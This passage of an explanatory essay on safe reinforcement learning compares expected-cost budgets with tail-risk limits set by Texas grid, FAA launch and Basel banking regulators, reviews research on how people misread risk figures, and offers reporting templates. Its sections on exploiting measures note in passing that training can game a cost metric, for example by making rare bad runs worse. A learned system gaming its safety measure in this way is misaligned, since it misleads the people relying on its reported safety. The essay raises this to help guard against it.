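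In Eckel and colleagues' test, CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 43 and a return near zero. In Tetteh and Fleming's, it had a mean cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. In Chemingui and colleagues' experiments, three quarters of its late training episodes were over budget. All three studies used an algorithm called CPO on the same task, but the amount of training, the settings and the test differed, so none of these results guarantees how a policy that someone else trains with CPO will perform.

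## Limits that regulators set beside an average

Regulators of power grids, rocket launches and banks also have to limit rare, severe losses. Texas grid regulators and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept an average and added further limits beside it. Banking supervisors replaced value at risk, the loss that a stated share of days does not exceed, with the average loss on the worst days. Anyone writing a cost budget can borrow from all three approaches and learn from how people misquoted the results.

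### The Texas power grid

In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out much of the power supply in Texas. Grid operators had to cut off as much as 20,000 megawatts of demand, and more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days. The state legislature then ordered the utility commission to set reliability requirements, and the commission adopted a standard in 2024.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* concerns loss-of-load events, shortages of supply so severe that the operator has to cut off customers against their will. The operator is ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of the state. It simulates a year thousands of times with different weather, demand and plant breakdowns, and the grid has to meet three criteria:

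1. *Frequency.* The average number of events is at most 0.1 per year.
2. *Duration.* At most 1% of the simulations contain an event that breaks the 12-hour limit.
3. *Magnitude.* At most 1% of the simulations contain an event in which the operator has to cut more demand in one hour than it can safely rotate, meaning cut in one neighbourhood after another so that none stays dark for long.

The rule's term for the 1% is *exceedance tolerance*. In safe reinforcement learning terms, the first criterion is an expected-cost budget and the other two are chance constraints.

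#### Why the average was not enough

The frequency criterion alone would count the 2021 storm as one event, the same as an hour's shortage on a summer evening. Pete Warnken, who is in charge of resource adequacy at ERCOT, told engineers that this average "does not address tail risk characteristics". In *Triple Metrics for Resource Adequacy*, Warnken (2024) finds the same weakness in expected unserved energy, the average amount of demand that goes unmet. A hundred one-hour shortages of 1,000 megawatts and a single 50-hour shortage of 2,000 megawatts both leave 100,000 megawatt-hours unserved. ERCOT still uses the measure to estimate costs and must report it under the rule, but no criterion depends on it.

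The added limit on magnitude is physical, because operators can rotate outages across only so much demand at one time, while the added limit on duration is a policy decision about how long an outage customers should have to accept.

Suppose ERCOT simulates one year 10,000 times. The frequency criterion allows 1,000 events in total. If each occurred in a different simulation and lasted three days, the grid would meet the required average exactly, but 10% of the simulations would break the 12-hour limit, ten times the 1% that the duration criterion tolerates. The grid would meet both criteria only if at most 100 of those events lasted longer than 12 hours.

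Like any chance constraint, the tolerances limit how often an outage exceeds a threshold but not by how much, so an outage of 13 hours and one of 13 days count the same. A grid could meet all three criteria with a 1% chance each year of another disaster like that of 2021. Over 30 years, if the years were independent, the chance of at least one would be 26%. The two tolerances also apply separately, so up to 2% of the simulations could break at least one limit.

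#### How people misquote the standard

The frequency criterion is an average over simulated versions of a single year. ERCOT simulates 2026 and 2029 separately, but conditions in a real decade change from year to year. If events did occur independently at a steady rate of 0.1 a year, 37% of decades would have none, 37% would have one and 26% would have two or more.

Some press reports of the rule left out the words "on average" and told readers that such outages should occur no more than once every 10 years. A reader who lived through two in a decade would conclude that the grid had failed its standard, although a grid that met the standard exactly would have two or more in about a quarter of decades.

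ERCOT itself makes a similar mistake in an April fact sheet for the public (ERCOT, 2026). It describes the limits on duration and magnitude as maximums across all simulated outcomes and leaves out the 1% tolerance. A reader would take them for caps on every simulated year, but the rule lets 100 simulations in 10,000 exceed each one.

The version in the fact sheet would also be a worse test. The longest outage in 100,000 simulations is at least as long as the longest in the first 1,000 of them, so a grid could pass a small study and fail a larger one. The share of simulations that break the limit does not tend to rise as more are run, and the estimate becomes more precise. A developer who promises that no test episode will exceed a cost of 25 has the same problem, because running fewer episodes makes the promise easier to keep. A promise that the policy will exceed 25 in at most 1% of episodes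 does not depend on how many episodes are run.

The standard also does not count power cuts caused by damaged lines or equipment, so a household could lose power every winter while the grid met all three criteria. The criteria apply to the region as a whole. ERCOT proposed modelling separate zones as well, which could reveal an area with a much higher risk, just as people living near a blind corner can bear most of the harm from delivery robots. ERCOT wanted the zonal results for information only, and commenters were evenly split on whether to produce them.

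#### The argument over what to simulate

Most of the dispute in 2026 has been over the inputs. ERCOT (2026) summarizes 15 sets of public comments and lists the contested assumptions, several of which could change whether the grid passes.

The average depends on how much weight each past year's weather gets. Earlier studies treated all historical years as equally likely, and ERCOT proposed giving recent years more weight. *February 2025 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026), a report by the leaders of ERCOT's working group on supply, describes a trial run in which this lowered the average number of events. Extra weight on bad recent years such as 2011 and 2021 only partly offset the reduced weight on the severe winter events of 1983 and 1989. Nine of the 11 commenters who addressed the proposal opposed it, and some of them asked for a proper probabilistic analysis by meteorologists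 instead.

The weights can change the average a lot. Suppose the simulation draws on 40 years of weather with equal weights. Two of those years produce two events each and the rest produce none, so the average is 0.1 events per year, exactly at the limit. If the modellers halve the chance of drawing either bad year, the average falls to 0.05 with no change to any power plant. The weather years are the start distribution of this test, and a budget writer who changes the mix of easy and hard episodes changes the result in the same way.

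Another dispute concerns how well plants withstand cold. ERCOT had assumed that the state's weatherization rules prevent 85% of weather-related breakdowns, and it proposed a lower figure for extreme temperatures. Seven of 12 commenters objected, and several cited the grid's performance in a January 2026 storm. *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments* (Warnken and Olson, 2026) confirms that the grid came through that storm without rotating outages. But peak demand was about 75,600 megawatts, well below the winter record of 80,560, so the storm gives little evidence of how plants would cope with a more severe one. ERCOT has also moved some simulated winter storms to January, because recent severe storms happened to fall in December and February, leaving January under-represented.

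Even the magnitude limit is based on an estimate. ERCOT used data from transmission companies to propose a limit of 13,988 megawatts for 2026, and the 2021 cuts would have exceeded it by about 6,000 megawatts. For 2029, ERCOT raised the figure to 14,509 megawatts in line with forecast demand. Most commenters accepted the 2026 figure, but some doubted the 2029 one. An overestimate of demand would also loosen the limit.

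#### The first assessment

The rule required ERCOT to start its first assessment in 2026. A trial run estimated that the 2026 grid would need about 15,000 megawatts of additional "perfect" capacity, meaning plants that never fail, to meet all three criteria. That is about a sixth of ERCOT's forecast summer peak.

The trial has already changed one planning figure, the *reserve margin*, which is the spare capacity above expected peak demand. *July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026) gives provisional targets of 22% for summer and 20% for winter, up from 13.75%. Different modelling assumptions may account for some of the increase, so the effect of the two tail limits alone is unclear.

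The official assessment fell behind schedule because of the demand forecast, though its criteria have not changed. In its June newsletter, ERCOT (2026) explains that its standard forecasting method produced about 368,000 megawatts of potential demand, more than four times May's peak, largely because of requests to connect data centres. Few people involved found the figure credible. The commission told ERCOT to use a forecast based on projects that had passed a stricter review, which delayed the assessment. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reports that officials warned in August that a pause on new data centre connections could also affect the forecast and the assessment.

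If the grid fails to meet the limits, ERCOT has to explain the shortfall and propose market changes with their costs, but nobody has to switch anything off. An independent monitor reviews the proposals, and the commission decides whether to act. The commission can compare the price of more capacity with the value of the electricity customers would lose, which ERCOT's fact sheet puts at $35,000 per megawatt-hour for planning. A cost budget for a learned system also needs a rule for what happens when the system exceeds it, and many published budgets have none.

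### Rocket launches

The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its 2020 licensing rule, Part 450, limits the danger to the public. The main limits per launch are below, where a *casualty* means a death or serious injury.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Collective risk | Expected casualties among the public | 0.0001 |
| Individual risk | Probability that any one person is a casualty | 0.000001 |
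| Conditional risk | Expected casualties if a foreseeable failure occurs | 0.001 |

Looser limits on collective and individual risk apply to people who work at neighbouring launch sites, and separate limits protect aircraft.

The collective figure is the sum of everyone's individual risk. If $P_j$ is the probability that person $j$ is a casualty, then

$$E_C = \sum_j P_j.$$

The collective limit alone would let a single person beside the flight path bear a risk of one in 10,000 at every launch. The individual limit caps that person's risk at one in a million, so a launch can reach the collective limit only if at least 100 people share the risk. Both limits apply per launch, so someone exposed to the maximum individual risk at 100 launches a year would face a risk of about one in 10,000 a year.

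The conditional limit deals with severity. Let $p_f$ be the probability of failure $f$, and $K_f$ the expected casualties if it happens. If a flight without failures harms nobody, then

$$E_C = \sum_f p_f K_f.$$

When $p_f$ is small, the average can be low even if $K_f$ is large. A rocket that fails once in 100,000 flights, with ten expected casualties per failure, has a collective risk of 0.0001, which is within the limit, but its conditional risk is 10,000 times the limit on conditional risk. The FAA added the conditional limit because the public is averse to a single accident with many casualties, even when the average over many launches is low.

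For a rocket that can fail in only one way, the collective and conditional limits are equally strict when the chance of failure is 10%. If the rocket fails more often, the collective limit is stricter. If it fails on 1% of flights, the conditional limit holds the collective risk to 0.00001, a tenth of what the collective limit allows.

Operators do not always have to meet the conditional limit. They can instead use a system that ends the flight before a failing rocket endangers people outside the controlled area, or convince the FAA that the vehicle has proved reliable enough in practice.

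A conditional limit suits learned systems well because it does not require an estimate of how often the failure happens, which is usually the hardest number to get. A delivery company cannot easily measure a one-in-a-million chance that a robot's camera fails in a crowd, but it can disable the camera on a test course with dummies, repeat the test 200 times, and measure the average harm. CVaR, by contrast, averages the harm over the worst tenth of all trips, so very rare camera failures hardly affect it.

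The conditional limit is still an average. Expected casualties of 0.001 given a failure could mean one chance in a thousand of one casualty, or one chance in a million of a thousand casualties. The limit also covers only failures that the operator foresees.

### Bank losses

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. In 2016 it decided to replace 99% value at risk, then its main measure for market trading, with 97.5% *expected shortfall*, the banking name for CVaR. In the convention of the earlier sections, this is CVaR 0.025, the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

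The committee's main complaint was that value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the threshold. Under the old measure, a trader could take on a small chance of an enormous loss without the bank having to hold more capital. Similarly, policy C's 90% VaR is zero however much its rare bad trips cost.

Value at risk can also make diversification appear to increase risk. Suppose a loan loses $100 with a probability of 0.8%. Its 99% value at risk is zero. A bank that holds two such loans with independent risks has a 1.6% chance of losing at least $100, so the pair has a 99% value at risk of $100. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because the figure for a combination is never higher than the sum of the figures for its parts. At the 97.5% level, it is $32 for each loan and $64 for the pair. The same problem with percentiles can arise when a company sets a limit for each of its delivery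 districts and adds the limits up. Every district can meet its limit while the company's overall risk is much larger than the sum suggests.

The committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% so that switching from value at risk to expected shortfall would not raise the requirement for ordinary risks. If losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, 99% value at risk is $2.33\sigma$ and 97.5% expected shortfall is $2.34\sigma$. The two differ much only when extreme losses are more common than the bell curve predicts.

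Critics of expected shortfall object that it is much harder to check against actual losses. With 99% value at risk, a supervisor counts the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast, and expects two or three in a year of 250 trading days. To check expected shortfall at 97.5%, the supervisor has to judge the size of the losses on about six days a year, and one extreme day can dominate the result.

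Expected shortfall also faces a theoretical objection. A forecaster can score predictions of an average by their squared errors, and the true average gets the best expected score. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that no scoring rule favors the true expected shortfall in this way, which led some to conclude that nobody could properly test it. Later work found a suitable score for forecasts that report value at risk and expected shortfall together, so the objection applies only to comparing forecasts of expected shortfall alone.

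The committee used expected shortfall to set capital and kept value at risk to check the bank's model. A trading desk loses the right to use its own model if losses exceed the 99% forecast on more than 12 days in a year, or the 97.5% forecast on more than 30. A developer can similarly limit CVaR in training and, in operation, measure the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a stated level. The developer will detect a badly wrong model sooner from that share than from an estimate of the tail.

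The committee also requires banks to calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe market stress, which they pick from a history that goes back at least to 2007. A bank therefore cannot lower its requirement by citing several quiet years. The equivalent for a delivery robot would be to calculate CVaR over market days and icy mornings, even if they made up few of its recent trips.

### Where learned systems differ

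These regulators can draw on knowledge that developers of learned systems often lack. ERCOT has decades of weather records and knows which plants exist and how often they break down. Launch analysts know how debris falls and where people live, and the FAA requires their results to agree with past accidents and tests or to be more cautious. A simulated floor with hazards and vases has no comparable link to a real pavement. A street may contain causes of harm that the simulator leaves out, so a 1% tolerance in the simulator may not offer the same assurance as the 1% in the Texas rule.

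The Texas dispute shows that good records don't settle the matter either. Experts disagreed about how much weight to give a 1983 storm and how a rule would affect frozen equipment, and these are much better understood than what a neural network will do in a situation unlike its training. It would take about 300 years without a long outage to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is at most 1%, so nobody can check the Texas tolerance by waiting, and confidence in the number depends on confidence in the model.

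A company whose robots make 100,000 trips a year collects far more observations than a bank, which gets about 250 trading days. The company can therefore measure common costs precisely and check moderately rare ones within months. This advantage shrinks each time the company retrains the policy, because the old trips were made under a different one. Market conditions change too, but a bank can recalculate what its present portfolio would have lost on any past day. A robot company cannot do this with old trips alone, because the new policy would have taken different actions and met different situations.

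Training can also exploit gaps in the measure, because reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns more reward while still meeting the formal constraint. For example, it can mix a harmless route with a very high-cost one to use up an average budget. Banking is a closer comparison than weather or falling rockets, which do not respond to how their risks are measured, because traders had an incentive to take risks beyond the 99% threshold. The committee could change its measure when it recognised this, but a training algorithm can find such a gap over millions of simulated steps before anyone has examined a trip.

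The thresholds also differ in origin. The Texas magnitude limit comes from how much load shedding the grid can physically rotate, and the FAA's limits are defined in terms of deaths and serious injuries. The benchmark budget of 25 is a convention. Adding a 1% tolerance or a CVaR limit at 25 would make the constraint stricter but would not justify 25 as an acceptable amount of harm.

A bank can cover a bad day's losses with capital it set aside on good days, so an average over the worst days is a sensible basis for deciding how much capital to hold. Injuries can't be covered this way, so a company that applies the banking measure to them still needs a limit on each person's risk, like the FAA's.

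## Writing a report that does not give false assurance

The Texas grid rule was precise, but some reporters left out "on average", which changed its meaning. A company that writes "our robots meet their safety limit of 25" leaves readers far more to guess. Searches of preprints found no experiment on what people think an expected-cost budget promises, though one may exist elsewhere. Even for food and health risks, *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile* reports no earlier experiments on how to explain the results of risk assessments to the public. The closest evidence is about similar statements, such as rain forecasts and flood warnings.

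### What people make of a chance of rain

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a 2002 survey that asked 750 people in public places in five cities what that forecast means. They could choose from three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. In all four European cities, people most often chose "30% of the time" as the best answer and the correct answer as the least appropriate.

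Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the misreading of percentages to a missing *reference class*, the set of things that the percentage refers to. In their example, a psychiatrist told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. An average cost of 20 is just as ambiguous if the writer doesn't specify whether it is per run, per hour or per resident.

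People who had spent more of their lives with such forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy* reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn found similar confusion in a later study of 450 college students, and that she estimated about half of people know the correct meaning.

Misreading the rain forecast hardly changed what people said they would do. On average, they would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 51% to 56%, whichever interpretation of the forecast they chose. Misreading a cost budget probably matters more, because someone who thinks a budget of 25 is a cap on each run will conclude that a run costing 1,000 cannot happen.

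### The "100-year flood"

An expected-cost budget limits an average, but it is easy to misread as an absolute limit. The hydrologist Richard Vogel described the same mistake with flood return periods in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy*, saying that people often take them for "absolutes instead of averages". A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year, so the chance of at least one during a 30-year mortgage is 26%.

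Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed a new housing development in Stockton, California, which lies around or below sea level behind a levee built to hold back a 100-year flood. Of the 114 households that replied, 34% said they knew the term "100-year flood", but only three defined it correctly, although most respondents had university degrees. Fewer than a quarter of the households replied, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole development. Under federal insurance rules, land behind such a levee is not in the floodplain. Two respondents had asked their estate agents whether they were buying in a floodplain and were told no. That answer was officially correct but left the buyers worse informed. The term "safe policy" can do the same to readers when it means only that the average cost is within budget.

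Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Joslyn tested the wording directly in *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017). They told 243 students about an imaginary creek, with flood levels labeled by return period, by yearly percentage chance or only by letters. Half the students read that the last 10-year flood had happened the year before, and the other half that it had happened ten years before. As the American Meteorological Society explains in *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, students who saw return periods thought a flood more likely when none had happened for ten years, as if one were due. Those who saw only letters thought it more likely after a recent flood. Percentages produced the least bias of either kind, and a second experiment with 803 people online showed the same pattern.

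Not every study favours percentages. Bell (2004), in *Efficient and Effective*, compared several descriptions of flood risk and found that people preferred concrete references. Bell recommended dropping "a 26 percent chance in 30 years", while "100-year flood" did better than expected. The writer of a report on a busy fleet can easily provide a concrete reference by counting bad runs, which happen every day.

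### Counts, percentages and words

Counts help most when readers have to combine several numbers. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 80% of cases but wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy people. Few readers can work out how many of those who test positive are ill. The problem is easier in *natural frequencies*. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people who test positive are ill. More people solve such problems with natural frequencies than with probabilities, but most still get them wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved them with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports 38.8% and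 19.7% among managers.

A confusing format can also make people more confident. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people saw a medical test described both in natural frequencies and in odds with likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a result points to disease. They found the second description harder to understand but rated the test as more accurate when it was described that way. A reader who doesn't understand "CVaR 0.1" may similarly assume that the developer has the risk under control.

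Counts have no clear advantage over percentages when readers only have to take in one number. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 99 articles on health numbers. It reports mixed results for percentages against counts and rates most of the evidence as weak. One large study found that people remembered a percentage less well with each extra decimal place, and there was firmer evidence that people calculate better when rates have the same denominator. *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) warns against "1 in X", which makes a risk seem larger than the equivalent percentage does and makes two risks hard to compare. Writing "20 of 1,000 runs, or 2%" avoids both problems.

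Words such as "rare" and "likely" are worse than numbers. In ten randomised trials that Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) reviewed in *Words or numbers*, people thought side effects were more probable when they read words than when they read numbers. Experts also disagree about what the words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of forecasts in Scotland, 53% of the forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered in frequencies.

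### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company may fear that readers will trust it less if it prints a range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with 4,249 people in four experiments. In the first, some participants read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was rated 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the figure alone and the range was small enough to be chance.

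Across the four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number slightly and hardly changed trust in its source. Verbal statements lowered trust in the number more than three times as much. The word "estimated" alone had no effect, because readers didn't notice any uncertainty. In a field test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range did not reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people.

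These were official statistics about the present, and readers may react differently to a company describing its own product. The results still suggest that a developer would lose little by replacing "an estimated 20" with "20 (range 17 to 23)".

### What to report

No format is best for every purpose, as Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker stress, so the writer has to start with the reader's decision. A council official may have to decide whether robots can keep using a street, while an engineer has to choose between two policies. In a talk summarised in *Why Are You Giving Me This Number*, by the health-literacy organisation IHA, Zikmund-Fisher recommends finding the "harm anchor", the point at which something needs to happen. For the official, this is the number that would justify closing the street to robots.

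A report on an expected-cost budget should then contain the following:

1. *The average and what it covers.* This includes the unit of cost, the start distribution, the version of the policy, and whether the total is discounted.
2. *The share of episodes over the budget.* A percentage allows comparisons, and a count per day shows what people on the street will see.
3. *CVaR with its level in words,* such as "the average of the worst 10% of runs", since papers use the number beside "CVaR" in opposite ways.
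4. *The worst episode and the number run.* A worst cost of 40 means little after ten runs and much more after 10,000.
5. *The worst-off group.* The writer should choose the groups before seeing the results.
6. *Success at the task.* In one of Tetteh and Fleming's training runs on the Ant task, the finished policy had a CVaR 0.1 of 6.1, far below the budget of 25. But its return was −628, while policies from a related method averaged 2,656. Someone who saw only the cost would have called it a success. The return had been 2,715 at one point in training, so a figure from the training log would have been just as misleading.
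7. *The conditions under which the figures stop holding,* with numbers where possible.
8. *What the budget does not promise.*

Much of this agrees with advice on communicating medical risks. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* lists principles including naming the population and the time period, using the same denominator throughout, and describing the uncertainty.

A disclaimer is not enough by itself. Gigerenzer and colleagues found Italian websites explaining that a 70% chance of rain does not mean rain for 70% of the time, yet most people surveyed in Milan misread the forecast. They may never have seen those sites, but a writer shouldn't count on readers finding a correction, so the main sentence has to be right without one.

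### One report, before and after

Suppose a fleet runs policy C 1,000 times a day, so that about 2% of its delivery runs cost 1,000 and the others cost nothing. In this example, a unit of cost is one second in which a robot blocks the pavement. The company has tested the policy on 10,000 runs, and its first report to the town council consists of one line:

> The delivery policy meets its safety limit of 25.

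The council has to decide whether the robots may keep using Harbour Street. A better report would read:

> The fleet makes 1,000 runs a day. The robot gets stuck on about 20 of them and blocks the pavement for 1,000 seconds (nearly 17 minutes) each time. About 12 of these blockages happen on Harbour Street, which only 40 runs a day use. The company's target is an average of at most 25 seconds of blockage per run, and the fleet meets it with an average of 20. The target does not limit the length of a single blockage, and it would allow an average of 25 blockages like these a day, even if all of them were on Harbour Street.
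>
> | Measure | Result in 10,000 test runs | 95% range |
> |---|---|---|
> | Average blockage per run | 20 seconds | 17 to 23 seconds |
> | Runs with more than 25 seconds of blockage | 200 (2%), or 20 a day | 17 to 23 a day |
> | Average of the worst 10% of runs (CVaR 0.1) | 200 seconds | 170 to 230 seconds |
> | Longest blockage | 1,000 seconds, the length of a full run | – |
> | Harbour Street runs with more than 25 seconds of blockage | 120 of 400 (30%), or 12 a day | 10 to 14 a day |
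> | Runs that delivered the parcel | 9,700 (97%) | 96.6% to 97.4% |
>
> The company tested software version 3.2 in dry weather and daylight in April and May. The figures do not cover snow, darkness or later versions. If more than 57 runs a day use Harbour Street, the average will exceed 25 seconds.

The two statements about Harbour Street use counts because readers easily confuse the percentages. Of all blockages, 60% happen there, and 30% of the runs there end in a blockage. The counts, 12 of the 20 blockages and 12 of the 40 runs, show both facts at once. The units matter too, because the example has an average of 20 seconds and an unrelated daily total of 20 blockages.

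The CVaR is 200 seconds, although no run blocked the pavement for exactly 200 seconds. The council can ignore this row, but it helps an engineer compare policy C with policy B, whose CVaR 0.1 is 100. The range for policy C's CVaR is narrow because at most about 2.3% of runs have any cost and no run can have a cost above 1,000. A general method that ignores these facts would give a higher upper limit.

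The 57 runs come from the start distribution. The average cost of a run is 300 seconds on Harbour Street and about 8.3 seconds elsewhere, so the overall average exceeds 25 seconds once more than 5.7% of runs are on Harbour Street. The council can use this threshold if the company asks to send more robots there.

The ranges describe the long-run rate, and single days will vary more. If blockages are independent, the fleet will have between 12 and 29 of them on about 19 days in 20. Days with 35 or more would happen by chance less than once a year, so the company could promise to investigate each one.

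Picking out the worst street after the test exaggerates its risk. Suppose the 10,000 runs covered 25 streets equally and every street had the same 2% risk. Each street would have eight costly runs on average, but the worst would typically have about 14, or 3.5% of its 400 runs. Luck cannot explain Harbour Street's 120 costly runs, but a street with 14 would need another test before anyone singled it out.

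### Words to replace

Misleading terms are common in current papers. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks, uses "remaining safe" for staying within a cost budget and calls the budget a "safety bound". In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "budget compliance" means that the average episode cost was within the budget, so "violations" are averages that exceed it, not individual episodes that do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) calls a measured cost of 57.20 ± 30.02 "a much tighter safety bound", though a measured average is not a bound.

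The table gives replacements for readers outside the field, using the fleet's figures where they apply.

| Wording | What a reader may understand | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "a limit of 25" | No run exceeds 25 | "a target of at most 25 for the average run" |
| "capped at 25" | Something stops the robot at 25 | Use it only if a controller does that; otherwise "averaged 20" |
| "guarantees a cost below 25" | It cannot go wrong | "a test of 10,000 runs puts the average between 17 and 23, with 95% confidence" |
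| "bounded cost" | The highest possible cost is small | "the average is below 25, and single runs reached 1,000" |
| "an expected cost of 20" | A typical run costs about 20 | "an average of 20: 98% of runs cost 0 and 2% cost 1,000" |
| "a safe policy" | It harms nobody | "a policy whose average cost met the target" |
| "no violations" | There will never be any | "none in 100 runs, so the true share could be up to 3%" |
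| "worst-case cost" | Nothing worse can happen | "the highest cost in 10,000 runs" |

A writer can rightly call a theorem a "guarantee" if they name the quantity it covers, its probability and its assumptions, as Vignola and colleagues do.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Critics may object that reporting several numbers confuses readers. Zikmund-Fisher himself advises that "less is more". In one study that Ancker and colleagues review, people had more trouble finding numbers in a table of drug facts when it included reading instructions or put the numbers in sentences. Fuller reports may also fail to help. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats* cites a 2020 study in which the way numbers were presented made no difference to what consumers and medical students understood.

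A report should lead with the one number that matters for the decision and put the rest in a table, a format that some of the studies in Ancker and colleagues' review found easier to use than text. "20 blockages a day" is at least as easy to understand as "meets its limit of 25" and much harder to misread. Nobody has tested the template above on readers, so a company should test it before using it. It could give the draft to 20 people outside the company and ask them how many runs will go over 25 tomorrow. The draft has failed if many of them answer "none".

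A second objection is that tail figures often suggest a precision they don't have. The CVaR 0.1 of 204 that Tetteh and Fleming report for OQ-SAC on PointPush1 had a standard deviation of 139 over three training runs. "About 200, with large differences between training runs" would be more honest than "204". Leaving the tail out would not solve the problem, because a small test measures the mean of a policy like C no more precisely than its tail. A writer who has too few episodes to report the tail should say that the average is uncertain too.

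The third objection is that developers will optimise for whatever they have to publish. They can do so without changing the robot's behaviour. If the company counted the outward and return halves of each trip as separate runs, the average blockage under policy C would fall from 20 seconds to 10, CVaR 0.1 from 200 to 100 and the longest blockage from 1,000 to 500, even though the pavement would still be blocked for 20,000 seconds a day. Training can also exploit a measure, for example by producing a policy that keeps the share of bad runs low by making each one much worse.

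Publishing only the average invites the same behaviour and hides more of it. Several measures together are harder to exploit. A policy that makes its rare bad runs worse will raise CVaR and the highest cost, even if the share of runs over budget stays the same. It also helps to fix the definition of a run before training, publish a daily total that doesn't depend on that definition, and let an outsider choose some of the test conditions. A determined company could still find a gap, so the council should also count complaints and injuries, which the training algorithm doesn't use.

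### A checklist for reviewers

Someone who has to judge another organisation's report can work through these steps:

1. *Work out how many bad runs to expect per day or year.* If the report doesn't allow this, ask for the share of runs over budget and the number of runs.
2. *Find out what one unit of cost stands for,* and whether a graver harm adds more than a minor one. If costs can be negative, good runs may be hiding bad ones in the average.
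3. *Check that the tested policy is the deployed one,* with the same software version, the same randomness and undiscounted totals. Figures from training don't count.
4. *Test the numbers against each other.* If costs are never negative, CVaR 0.1 cannot exceed ten times the mean, and the share of runs over 25 cannot exceed the mean divided by 25.
5. *Look for the number of test runs.* If none of *n* independent runs went over budget, the true share could still be about 3/*n*. Ask also how many policies the developer trained and tested before choosing this one.
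6. *Ask who was worst off* and whether the writer chose the groups in advance. If the report has no breakdown and costs are never negative, divide the average by a group's share of runs to see how bad its average could be.
7. *Compare cost with success at the task.* A robot that never leaves the depot has a perfect safety record.
8. *Change the mix.* Recalculate the average with twice as many hard runs, and see whether it still meets the target.
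9. *Question every "limit", "cap", "guarantee" and "bound".* Ask what enforces it, and whether it applies to each run or only to the average.
10. *Ask what happens when a figure gets worse.* The report should name the number that triggers action, the person who checks it and the action that follows, such as taking the robots off Harbour Street.
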